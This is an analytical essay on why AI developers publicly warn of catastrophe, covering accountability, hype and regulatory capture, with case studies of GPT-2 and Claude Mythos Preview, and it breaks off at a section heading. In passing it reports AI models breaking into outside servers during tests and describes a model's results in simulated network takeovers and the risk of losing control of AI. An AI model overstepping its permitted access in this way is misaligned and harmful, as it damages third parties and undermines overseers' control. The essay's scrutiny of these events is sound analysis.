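# Corporate communication about catastrophic AI risk: motives, evidence and effects on accountability

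## What AI developers say about catastrophe, and what accountability means

Corporate communication about catastrophic AI risk means public statements by companies that build advanced AI, or by their leaders and staff, that the technology could cause mass death, the breakdown of society or, at the extreme, human extinction. The most important of these companies are the developers that train the most capable general AI models: OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (maker of Claude), Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and a few others. Firms do not usually talk about their own products this way, and people have offered several explanations for why AI companies do.

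Some critics think AI companies' warnings of catastrophe sell products, because a technology that could end the world sounds powerful. Others think the companies use the warnings to seek regulation that suits them, or as a substitute for duties that a court or regulator could enforce. Critics also say the warnings draw attention away from AI's present harms, such as fraud, discrimination and sexual deepfakes. Defenders reply that the people who give the warnings believe them, and that the warnings have led to real safeguards and laws. This section first covers who said what and when, because the companies differ, and then the meaning of "accountability", a word people use for anything from an apology to a lawsuit.

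### Who has warned, and when

Fear of AI catastrophe predates the companies that now develop AI. Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that AI would eventually take control from humans, according to ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). The corporate record starts with Sam Altman, now chief executive of OpenAI, some months before OpenAI existed. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, a post on his personal blog, Altman (2015) called the development of superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought some other threats, such as an engineered virus, were more certain to happen, but doubted that a virus would kill everyone. In June 2015, while he was setting up OpenAI, he said that AI "will probably, most likely lead to the end of the world", and that there would be great companies in the meantime, according to Obsolete's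 *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, a newsletter article of December 2024. By the end of 2024, Elon Musk, who runs xAI, had been warning loudly about AI for over a decade.

The best-known warning is the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, released by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety on 30 May 2023: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..." The signatories included Altman; Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind; Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic; and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed. Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Meta, did not sign, as IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they're ushering in risk of extinction*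 (2023) noted, and CIO Dive found nobody from Amazon on the list.

The sentence specifies no action and nobody to carry one out, so it contains no commitment a signatory could break. The Center had the more modest aim of opening up discussion and letting experts who took the most severe risks seriously see how many others did too.

Over the next two years, some of the same leaders sounded much more optimistic. In November 2023 Altman told an interviewer that he did not expect everyone to go extinct and that "we're heading towards the best world ever". The only downside he specified in *The Intelligence Age*, a September 2024 blog post, was upheaval in labour markets. A month later Amodei published a 14,000-word essay on how well things could go, partly to answer his reputation as a "doomer", according to Obsolete. Altman remained optimistic in 2025. In June he wrote that humanity was close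 to building superintelligence, or AI that exceeds human capabilities. The downside that Jackson (2025) picked out of his post, in *Sam Altman Reveals How Superintelligence Will Transform the 2030s*, was again lost jobs. That September Altman opened another post, *Abundant Intelligence*, with the "astonishing" growth in the use of AI services. Nearly all the 2025 evidence is Altman's own writing, so I would be wary of inferring an industry-wide change from it.

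In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic again issued stark warnings, this time about recursive self-improvement, the stage at which AI systems design and train their successors with little human involvement. Daily Sabah reported that Anthropic called this plausible but uncertain and spoke of a "loss of control", while OpenAI predicted it by March 2028 and treated it as a goal. Both suggested some form of international coordination to slow the whole industry down. Critics noted that both companies had just filed preliminary papers for a stock-market listing.

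In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI start-up, and Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests. Meta reported a similar case in August. By mid-September two former Anthropic safety researchers had publicly expressed their fears, Amodei had called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and Altman had agreed that development "should be slower than it otherwise could be". On 23 September Amodei and Altman both urged world leaders to act (Compton and Lachter, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs warn AI could threaten humanity without safeguards*). Altman warned the UN Security Council that people could lose control of AI and that a single company, country or person could use it to dominate the rest. In October Hassabis told a summit in Dublin that recent hacking by AI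 agents amounted to early warning shots (Rai, *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman*).

The latest statements came on 30 November 2026, exactly four years after ChatGPT launched and about two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading. Amodei published a second essay, and hours later Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, argued that even a perfectly aligned AI, one that shares human aims, could escape human control if it were far enough beyond human understanding. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* covers both texts.

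### Companies whose leaders dismiss the risk

Others in the industry have usually said that AI will do enormous good and that its risks are manageable. Asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg answered "more hysterical". In April 2024 he said, more cautiously, that nothing he or others would be working on in the next year was close to being an existential risk. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells developers most of their chips, told a *New Yorker* writer in 2023 that he had never worried about the technology and that it was "no different than how microwaves work". Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in June 2023 that he was not at all worried about the arrival of AI with general human-level ability, though his technology chief had signed the extinction statement days or weeks earlier.

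Obsolete, which reports all these remarks, argues that if talk of extinction served Big Tech's interests, more of its leaders would talk that way. It notes that in 2024 Musk was the only current head of a Big Tech firm who explicitly did. I think this is a good argument against an industry-wide conspiracy. It is a weaker argument against the narrower suspicion that the talk serves the particular firms that engage in it, because a company that sells chips to any buyer has different interests from one that sells access to a few very capable models.

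The dismissals all date from 2024 or earlier, and the account of Meta needs correcting. Late in 2026 its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and that humanity might lose control of it. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes a sharp reply from Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, who broadly agreed with the post but pointed out that Wang had not said Meta would slow down or that the government should intervene.

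### What a count of OpenAI's words can tell

Remarks by chief executives are a small part of what a company publishes. For *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) collected 424 articles from the news and research pages of OpenAI's website, dated from December 2015 to July 2025. They grouped related words, such as "safe", "safely" and "safety", into single concepts and tallied each concept by year.

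Some form of the word "ethics" appears in 16 of the 424 articles (3.8%), and only once in 11 of those. It appears most often in an announcement about a new compliance officer, whose previous job title included the word. "Safe" and "risk" are much more common.

| Concept | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (to July) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe, safety | 121 | 64 | 384 | 687 | 322 |
| risk | 19 | 45 | 203 | 386 | 199 |
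| responsible | 8 | 5 | 50 | 28 | 37 |
| ethics | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 3 |

These are raw counts. Wilfley and colleagues did not divide them by the number of articles or words that OpenAI put out each year, so some of the rise may just be a company publishing more. It can't all be that, since "responsible" fell from 50 to 28 between 2023 and 2024 while "safe" went from 384 to 687. (The "ethics" row has a small puzzle in it. Across all years it adds up to 16, but 11 articles with one use and five with two or three must give at least 21. The row may be a count of articles.)

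The bigger difficulty is that each word can refer to different things. The tally for "risk" does not separate the risk of extinction from the risk of a data leak, and the tally for "safety" includes child safety, which concerns a present harm. Wilfley and colleagues give an example of how a word count can mislead. Mentions of "policy" jumped to 143 in 2017 because it is a technical term in reinforcement learning, where a policy is the rule by which a system picks its actions. Part of the 2019 rise in "safety" comes from a piece of software called Safety Gym. Mentions of "risk" peaked in 2024, the year Altman's essay left out extinction, which would be odd if the tally measured warnings of catastrophe.

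Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI engages in significant "ethics washing", the use of ethical language as cover for a lack of real constraint. Their counts don't establish this, because they show only which vocabulary OpenAI prefers. The researchers leave it to future research to compare OpenAI's words with its technical practice and to compare OpenAI with other companies.

### Warnings, commitments, obligations and liability

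In 2007 Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or a regulator. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Many researchers have adopted this definition. Under it, a company that publishes a long safety report is transparent but not accountable if nobody can demand the information it left out or penalise it for what the report reveals.

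An invented example helps show which kinds of corporate statement create such a relationship. Suppose the chief executive of a developer called Halden believes its next model could help an amateur make a deadly virus.

When she says so in an interview, she is giving a warning. The public may learn something from it, but nobody gains any power to question her, and if she turns out to be wrong or insincere, she loses some reputation at most.

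Halden then publishes a policy under which outside biologists will test each model before release to see whether it helps untrained people through the difficult laboratory steps. If it does, Halden will hold the model back. This is a voluntary commitment, a promise of specific conduct that no outside body can enforce. (Developers call a full policy of this kind a safety framework.) It is a fairly good commitment because it names a harm, an action and a way to tell whether Halden took the action. Journalists and employees can now compare Halden's conduct with the policy and embarrass the company if it falls short, but Halden can rewrite the policy at any time.

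Next, the legislature requires the same test, and the results go to an agency that can fine Halden or block the release. Halden now has an obligation and, for the first time, faces a forum in Bovens's full sense.

Finally, suppose Halden releases the model, someone uses it to infect a town, and the survivors sue. If a court finds Halden negligent and orders it to pay, Halden bears legal liability, which is responsibility for harm after the fact, usually to the people harmed. This liability does not depend on the testing law. Survivors might win under ordinary negligence rules in a country with no AI statute, and passing the test would not necessarily protect Halden. Halden could also owe a fine for skipping the test even if nobody fell ill.

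In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, and they called this a commitment every leading lab should be willing to make. As Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they did not say where the first limit on capability should sit, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that broke it. The text is a warning accompanied by a statement of intent and a proposal, and it does not yet specify any conduct that anyone could test.

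In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a federal law that would impose obligations and let the government block dangerous models. He also announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. The delay is a specific action, but Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he presented his company's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. It adds that he wants any such law to leave civil liability in place. Asking for a law does not itself create an obligation. Greg Casar, a Texas congressman who has proposed a ban on superintelligence, made the same point when he replied, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better," as reprinted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

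### The substitution argument

Behind Casar's remark is a worry that the blog posts might be one reason the laws don't arrive. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Developers give catastrophe a prominent place in what they say.
2. They gain by doing so.
3. The warnings stand in for obligations that developers would otherwise accept or face.
4. Developers are less answerable for their conduct as a result.

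An older version of the idea concerns corporate ethics. Wilfley and colleagues cite several scholars who fear that vague signals, such as a published ethics statement, can be "substituted for substantive accountability". An ethics statement might reassure legislators enough that they drop a bill, but a warning frightens people, and frightened people tend to want more rules. Anyone who argues that warnings also weaken accountability therefore needs to explain how. One possible explanation is that a company that warns comes across as the responsible party, best left to handle the problem. Lawmakers may also come to rely on its expertise, or the warning may place the danger in a future that no current bill needs to address.

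The first premise holds for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in 2023 and 2026. The evidence is weaker for those companies in 2024 and 2025, and Nvidia's record contradicts the premise.

The second premise covers several kinds of gain: attention, investment, customers and friendly regulation. For instance, a company that withholds a model as too dangerous also publicizes that it has built one. The critics in the Daily Sabah report mostly focus on this premise. Gary Marcus, an academic known for his criticism of AI hype, said that the companies' talk of slowing down looked to him like "pre-IPO marketing". Even if he is right that the companies gain, they may still be sincere, because people can profit from saying what they believe. The third premise doesn't strictly depend on the second, since a sincere warning that cost Halden money could still make a legislature complacent.

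David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's top AI adviser, accuses Anthropic of spreading fear to bring about regulation that would sideline its competitors. This accusation fits poorly with the substitution argument, under which warnings prevent obligations rather than produce them. Critics who hold both views need a more specific explanation, for instance that developers secure weak rules that then crowd out stronger ones.

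The substitution argument depends most on its third premise, which is a counterfactual claim. O₁ denotes the obligations developers face in the actual world, in which they warn, and O₀ denotes those they would have faced had they kept quiet. Only O₁ can be observed. The argument requires O₁ to be weaker than O₀. If O₁ is stronger, the warnings complement obligations, and if the two are equal, the warnings have no effect on them.

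Suppose the country still has no testing law two years after the Halden interview. Legislators may have shelved a planned bill because Halden seemed to be handling the matter. Or the interview may have prompted the first bill, which is moving slowly and is still half-finished in committee. Or the government may have collapsed for an unrelated reason before the bill could pass. An outsider would see a loud warning and no law in all three cases, so the presence of warnings alongside weak rules cannot prove substitution.

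Better evidence would come from the reasons lawmakers gave for dropping or passing a bill, and from what developers said when they opposed one. If Halden's lobbyists told a committee that the published policy made the law unnecessary, that would be strong evidence, though strictly about the policy and not the interview. Comparing developers that warn with developers that don't is of limited use, because a law on advanced models binds Meta as much as Anthropic, and a warning from either can change the rules for both. Comparing periods is also difficult, because the warnings grew louder in 2026, the same year as the Hugging Face break-in and midterm elections that, The Business Times reports, made safety legislation more likely.

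The answer may also differ from one harm to another. Warnings could lead to a duty to test models for help with biological weapons while a bill on sexual deepfakes is delayed. Developers would then be more answerable for the first harm and less for the second, so the fourth premise means little until someone specifies the harm and the forum.

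## Whether warnings of danger help to sell AI

The substitution argument assumes that developers gain something by warning, and one supposed gain is publicity. Spelled out, the advertising argument goes like this:

1. A warning that an AI system is dangerous implies that it is powerful.
2. People treat power as a sign of commercial value.
3. The promise of value attracts investors, customers and recruits.

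The warning doesn't have to be false for this to work, and the person giving it doesn't have to be thinking about sales.

### Who makes the argument

Lee Vinsel's *You’re Doing It Wrong* (2021) introduced the term "criti-hype", meaning criticism of a technology that accepts its makers' inflated claims but treats them as bad news. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* connects the term with an example from the writer Cory Doctorow: Meta's chief executive keeps telling investors that the company is building technology that is amazingly good at making people buy things. A critic who believes this and calls it a sinister form of mind control is repeating Meta's sales pitch.

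Vinsel was writing about critics of technology companies, but others have since made a similar complaint about the companies themselves. Emily Bender, a linguist who wrote the 2025 book *The AI Con* with the sociologist Alex Hanna, appears in a BBC article called "Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them". She described the warnings as "part of this pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). In her view, the companies exaggerate what their systems can do.

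Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, argues that warnings of danger help to sell AI even when they aren't exaggerated or intended as marketing. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) responds to Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who resigned in September 2026 and insisted that his colleagues' fear was no marketing stunt. Serazio replies that a warning can be "both alarmist and advertising". He reasons that companies with enormous valuations need to be selling enormously powerful technology, and that an AI that can wipe out civilisation "can surely handle some work emails".

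Olson (2026), in *AI’s White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype*, called fear "the ultimate sales pitch" and said the strategy had worked brilliantly. But she thought that by April 2026 talk of extinction had gone out of fashion and executives were frightening people about their jobs instead. If she is right that fear sells AI, much of that success may come from fear of job losses rather than fear of extinction.

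### How much evidence each step has

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, list the benefits that people attribute to talk of extinction: it makes a company's technology sound sophisticated, makes its jobs sound important and encourages investment. They present these benefits as facts but did not measure them. They cite only a *Nature* editorial for the effect on investment and nothing for the effect on recruitment. Elsewhere in the paper, they list whether companies benefit from such talk among the issues people disagree on.

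Anthropic's valuation doesn't show whether warnings of danger help to sell AI, because investors might have been paying for the company's growth alone. The valuation had reached $965 billion by June 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026), which also described Anthropic as one of the fastest-growing start-ups ever.

Serazio examined more than seventy television commercials for AI. The themes he found included entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency, and some commercials suggested friendly, domestic uses, such as organising a book club or writing a child's fan letter. If fear of extinction sold chatbots to ordinary households, one would expect some commercials to appeal to it. The advertising argument is therefore more plausible for investors and large corporate buyers than for the general public.

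The closest experimental evidence comes from research on warning labels for violent television. In 1996 Brad Bushman and Angela Stack tested two theories about these labels. The "tainted fruit" theory holds that a label puts viewers off by suggesting that the programme could harm them, while the "forbidden fruit" theory holds that it attracts them by challenging their freedom to watch. Wren summarises their three experiments in *Forbidden Fruit vs. Tainted Fruit*. In the first, warning labels increased interest in violent programmes, especially when the warning came from an authority such as the US Surgeon General. In the second, labelled programmes particularly interested people who scored high on reactance, a tendency to resist being told what to do. The third compared a purely informative label ("this film contains some violence") with one that added "viewer discretion is advised", and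 the label with the advice raised interest more.

That last result makes the study hard to apply to AI. In the advertising argument, warnings increase sales by giving information about the product. In the experiment, adding an instruction made the difference, and a chief executive who says AI might kill everyone isn't instructing anybody to stay away from it. Gosselt and colleagues (2012), in *Litmus Test of the Forbidden Fruit Effect*, cite an overview in which restrictive ratings attracted people aged 8 to 17 but could put off younger children. Young people choosing films are a very different audience from pension funds deciding whether to buy shares. The study applies best to cases where a company announces a model but withholds it, which has happened at least twice.

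### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model (a program that predicts the next word of a text) with 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) claimed that the model wrote coherent paragraphs and beat previous records on several standard tests. OpenAI worried that people would use GPT-2 to produce misleading news, impersonate others online and automate spam, so the company released only a much smaller version.

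These are ordinary kinds of misuse, and the announcement contained no warning of catastrophe. OpenAI was also fairly frank about the model's weaknesses. GPT-2 sometimes wrote about fires burning under water, and even on topics common in its training data it produced reasonable text only about half the time. OpenAI admitted that it had picked the published samples by hand, that other researchers could reproduce the model, and that it wasn't sure it had made the right decision. Still, a line near the end told interested readers that OpenAI was hiring.

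Over the next nine months the company released larger versions in stages.

| Month in 2019 | Largest public version (parameters) | What OpenAI reported at the time |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Concern about misuse |
| May | 355 million | Many others could already train something similar |
| August | 774 million | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion | "No strong evidence of misuse so far" |

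Outside researchers also studied the model. In August OpenAI reported a Cornell study in which 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had chosen the GPT-2 articles from the model's outputs. OpenAI said such results made it more cautious about releasing models, but it released the 774-million-parameter version in the same post. OpenAI also reported that by November a team at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. It still released the full model, partly because releasing it seemed to add little danger. In another Cornell survey, the full model had scored 6.91 out of 10 for credibility and the next largest version 6.72.

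The lack of known misuse has at least three possible explanations. OpenAI may have overestimated the danger, the delay may have helped prevent misuse, or people may have misused the model without being detected. OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't be aware of every threat. Opinion at the time was split. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) made a case for release without claiming to have the answer, while The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the company.

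OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 can't have been meant to sell copies of the model, because OpenAI eventually gave it away with its code. The warning could have advertised OpenAI as a place to work or invest. The announcement is equally consistent with OpenAI's own explanation, that it was trying out a new publication policy.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who both worked on the GPT-2 announcement, later co-founded Anthropic. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it too would withhold from general release. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line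 of code that automated tests had run five million times. Anthropic warned that as such abilities spread, the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe".

Anthropic gave the model to eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 others, so that they could repair their software before attackers caught up. It promised up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $125 per million output tokens. The programme therefore also gave some of the world's largest companies a free trial of the model. Anthropic said from the start that it hoped eventually to offer models of this class at scale, and by October it had three tiers of access for security professionals.

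Outsiders had trouble checking the claims. Anthropic described some flaws that developers had already fixed, but for many others it published only a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that lets a company prove later what it knew without revealing the details now. That's sensible if the flaws are real, but it leaves sceptics little to examine. The announcement also didn't include a false-alarm rate or show how many of the same flaws an older model would have found with the same budget. An article published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute treated the episode as part of a familiar pattern in which AI executives call their own products dangerous. The series it belongs to argues that people should rely on rigorous research instead of industry leaders.

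Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that had run cyber tests on AI models since 2023, got early access to Mythos Preview. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also ran a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which it estimated would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, also made by Anthropic, averaged 16.

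The simulated network had no defenders watching it, and the test didn't penalize the model for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to them, but said it couldn't be sure about well-defended ones. The model failed a second simulation, of an industrial network. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that AISI tested a newer version in May, which completed the corporate attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10.

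*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a broader review by the research organisation Epoch AI, partly supports the sceptics. It separates finding a flaw from exploiting it, which means writing the code that turns the flaw into an attack. Combining about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of exploitation, Epoch estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. The evidence on finding flaws was much less clear. Serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 organisations rose to 262% above their 2025 level in May, but Anthropic's credits had also paid for a great deal of extra searching. In curl, a heavily audited piece of software, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems better than earlier tools had.

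So Anthropic's warning was substantially true about exploitation and perhaps overstated about discovery. This doesn't show why Anthropic gave the warning. AISI would have found a strong model whether Anthropic held the model back because it feared what hackers would do or planned the whole thing as a publicity campaign. The law firm Stephenson Harwood also notes that judging Anthropic's motives was never AISI's task.

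The tests rule out a pure bluff, which counts against the "unsubstantiated" part of Bender's charge. They don't refute Serazio's argument and may strengthen it, since confirmation from a government laboratory is better publicity than anything a company can say about itself. A failed test wouldn't have settled the motive either, because sincere people also overestimate their own inventions.

Even a sincere warning can look like hype. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that the companies work with new models weeks before the public sees them, so they often warn about progress that nobody else can observe.

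### Would anyone else sell a product this way?

Other industries don't advertise the dangers of their products. Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, asks readers to imagine Ford publishing a glossy report on its concern that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames, and adding that it can do nothing as long as less cautious carmakers exist. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, recalls the American cigarette executives who met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 to discuss the evidence against smoking. They decided to ask for more research, and spent decades casting doubt on the harm. Both writers use these comparisons to criticise AI companies, but the comparisons also count against the idea that fear sells, because carmakers and cigarette companies spent fortunes on marketing and never tried using it.

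A defender of the advertising argument can reply that catching fire doesn't make a truck better, but the same capability sometimes makes an AI model both dangerous and useful. This is clearly true of Mythos Preview. A model that can break into a network can also help the network's owner find the weak points before an attacker does, as Anthropic argued when it announced the model.

The reply works much less well for warnings about loss of control. When Anthropic warns that criminals could misuse a model, a buyer learns that the model is very good at doing what its user wants. Altman's warning that people could lose control of AI describes a defect, since a future model might not do what its user wants. Serazio overlooks this difference when joking about work emails. An AI capable of overthrowing its owners could presumably answer their emails, but a company might reasonably not want to buy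 it. The second step of the argument, from power to value, is therefore strong for warnings of misuse but weak for the extinction warnings that attract most of the criticism. Investors might still hear "extremely capable" and assume that someone will fix the control problem, but no source here tests whether they think that way.

Warnings can also harm the companies that issue them. They give legislators a reason to regulate and the public a reason to be hostile, and they can drive staff away as well as attract them. Coxon, for example, took the danger seriously and quit. If warnings were reliably profitable, Microsoft and Nvidia would probably issue more of them, but their chief executives have dismissed the fear. Warnings could still bring some gain, since the same speech could win over investors and lose goodwill. But the net gain is uncertain, and warnings make sense as a deliberate sales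 strategy only if the net gain is positive, or the company at least believes it is.

### The share offerings of 2026

Critics have often pointed to the timing of the June 2026 warnings. Anthropic announced its confidential filing on 1 June, according to ArcaMax, and called for a coordinated slowdown within days. The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026) reported that OpenAI, which had also announced a filing, issued its own warning the next Monday.

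Anthropic had some reason to want good publicity. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) noted that companies are Anthropic's biggest customers and that many were having second thoughts about the cost of AI. The consultancy Bain surveyed nearly 1,000 companies and found that the expected value "didn't arrive". A firm in that position might want investors to think about the technology's future power instead of what customers are paying for it now.

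But the critics disagree about how the warnings were supposed to help. Gary Marcus thought the "pre-IPO marketing" he complained of was meant to calm a public backlash. On that view, the companies appeal to a fearful public by promising restraint. Ian Bremmer, writing for GZERO Media in September, argued that the warnings created excitement about the products, but also that both companies were short of cash and data centres and would benefit from a slower race. He thought some of their concern was legitimate, too.

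Other evidence suggests that share offerings lead companies to make their warnings milder. Technology Magazine's *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei Reverse Job Doom Narrative* says both men softened their predictions of mass job losses ahead of the offerings, on the reasoning that large investors prefer predictable growth to a labour crisis. The State of AI's *AI Companies Spent Three Years Selling Fear* (2026) claims that bankers wanted the fear toned down, but it relies on a second-hand report and deserves little weight. A share offering explains little about companies' warnings if it can account for both louder and quieter ones. A critic could argue that investors dislike talk of unemployment and like talk of superintelligence, but this would need evidence about investors.

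The listings could explain at most the timing or volume of the 2026 statements, since Altman was warning about superhuman AI in 2015 and OpenAI had been asking for an international authority since 2023. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* objected in June that calls for coordination required no sacrifice from the companies. That was a fair point about the June statements, but it applies less well to Amodei's decision in November to delay training Anthropic's next model, which he announced after the company's shares had begun trading. If the warnings had been meant only to get the shares sold, the company would have had no reason to continue them, although a listed company still has an interest in its share price.

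Anthropic's listing makes a better test possible. Researchers could compare how its shares move after a warning with how they move after ordinary product news, adjusting for changes in the wider market. If the shares reliably rose after warnings, that would be the first direct support for the claim about investors among this debate's main examples, though it would not show what Amodei intended.

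## Whether warnings are a bid for rules that favour large developers

A developer could also profit from its warnings if they led to a law that cost its rivals more than it cost the developer. Critics call this regulatory capture, which means that regulation comes to serve the regulated firms instead of the public. The charge is easier to check than the claim that fear sells AI, because anyone can read the terms of a proposed rule.

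### Capture, bootleggers and Baptists

In his classic paper "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually obtain the regulation that governs them and that it mainly benefits them. A rule that keeps out newcomers may be worth a fortune to a few established firms, so they lobby hard for it, while each customer loses only a little through higher prices and barely notices. American airlines are a standard example. The Civil Aeronautics Board decided which carriers could operate, and in 40 years it never approved a new airline to fly the main long-distance routes (The Alpena News, *Against AI regulatory capture*, 2026).

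Some writers use "capture" only when firms take over an agency that already exists, though Stigler's theory also covers firms that create the rules themselves. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, prefers "regulatory robbery" for AI because he thinks big business is creating the rules.

Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked for American regulators, explained in 1983 how such rules win public support. His example was laws that banned alcohol sales on Sundays. Baptists backed them on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, benefited because the laws closed their legal competitors one day a week. Politicians could vote with the Baptists and also please the bootleggers. The two groups didn't need to conspire, and the bootleggers' profits didn't make the Baptists' moral objections to alcohol wrong.

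In the AI version, people who fear a catastrophe are the Baptists and large developers are the bootleggers, but one company can be both. Anthropic's staff may sincerely fear a catastrophe while its shareholders profit from a law meant to prevent one. Examining the form of the rule is therefore more useful than asking which of the two the company really is. A law that stopped people drinking on Sundays would have satisfied the Baptists just as well, but the bootleggers needed one that closed the shops while people still wanted to drink.

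### Who makes the charge, and what they stand to gain

David Sacks, the former Trump adviser, told a podcast in May 2025 that loss of control and widespread job loss were legitimate worries, but that people were hyping them beyond the evidence and had an "agenda", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an article that takes his side. That October he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups, as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. By August 2026 he was criticising a proposed federal testing body, which he called a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicted that it would slow the industry and become "pure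 regulatory capture".

A queue would delay every developer in it, though, including Anthropic and OpenAI, which by June 2026 were releasing new models every four to six weeks, according to Daily Sabah. It would amount to regulatory capture only if the wait hurt their rivals more. That might happen if a start-up ran out of money while waiting, but Sacks would need to show that.

In October 2023, Yann LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of "massive corporate lobbying" and said that if they succeeded, the result would be a "catastrophe" in which a small number of companies controlled AI, according to Tech Newsday's *Meta’s chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023). Anthropic later reported a cyberattack that it said AI had carried out almost without human help, and a US senator responded by calling for tougher regulation. LeCun then repeated the charge,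 saying that companies like Anthropic were using questionable studies to obtain rules that would disadvantage open models, whose parameters (also called weights) anyone can download and run, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*.

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who teaches AI to a very large online audience, made a more general version of the argument in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, his 2024 Halloween letter in The Batch. He wrote that companies training large models had pushed governments to burden their competitors, including open-source ones, but he named no company and gave no example. He also admitted that any particular person's motives "are hard to guess" and said he preferred to argue about the effects of policies.

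The accusers have interests of their own. Sacks is a venture capitalist who made much of his fortune from technology companies, as Gizmodo pointed out. On both occasions LeCun worked for Meta, which was giving away the weights of its Llama models. Ng said in the letter that he strongly favoured open source. He also ran a fund that starts AI companies, but he sat on the board of Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, so he had interests on both sides. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) question the sincerity of some accusations of capture, particularly those that suit the companies making them, and cite LeCun as one example.

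Anthropic's defenders have interests too. Reid Hoffman, who called the company "one of the good guys", is a partner at a firm that has invested in it, as Fortune (2025) noted. Anthropic's Jack Clark, whose post had provoked Sacks, called the attack "perplexing" and said that the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. An interest doesn't make an argument false, so Anthropic's warnings could be right despite its stake in regulation, and LeCun's objection could be right despite Meta's stake in open models.

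### The licence that Altman proposed

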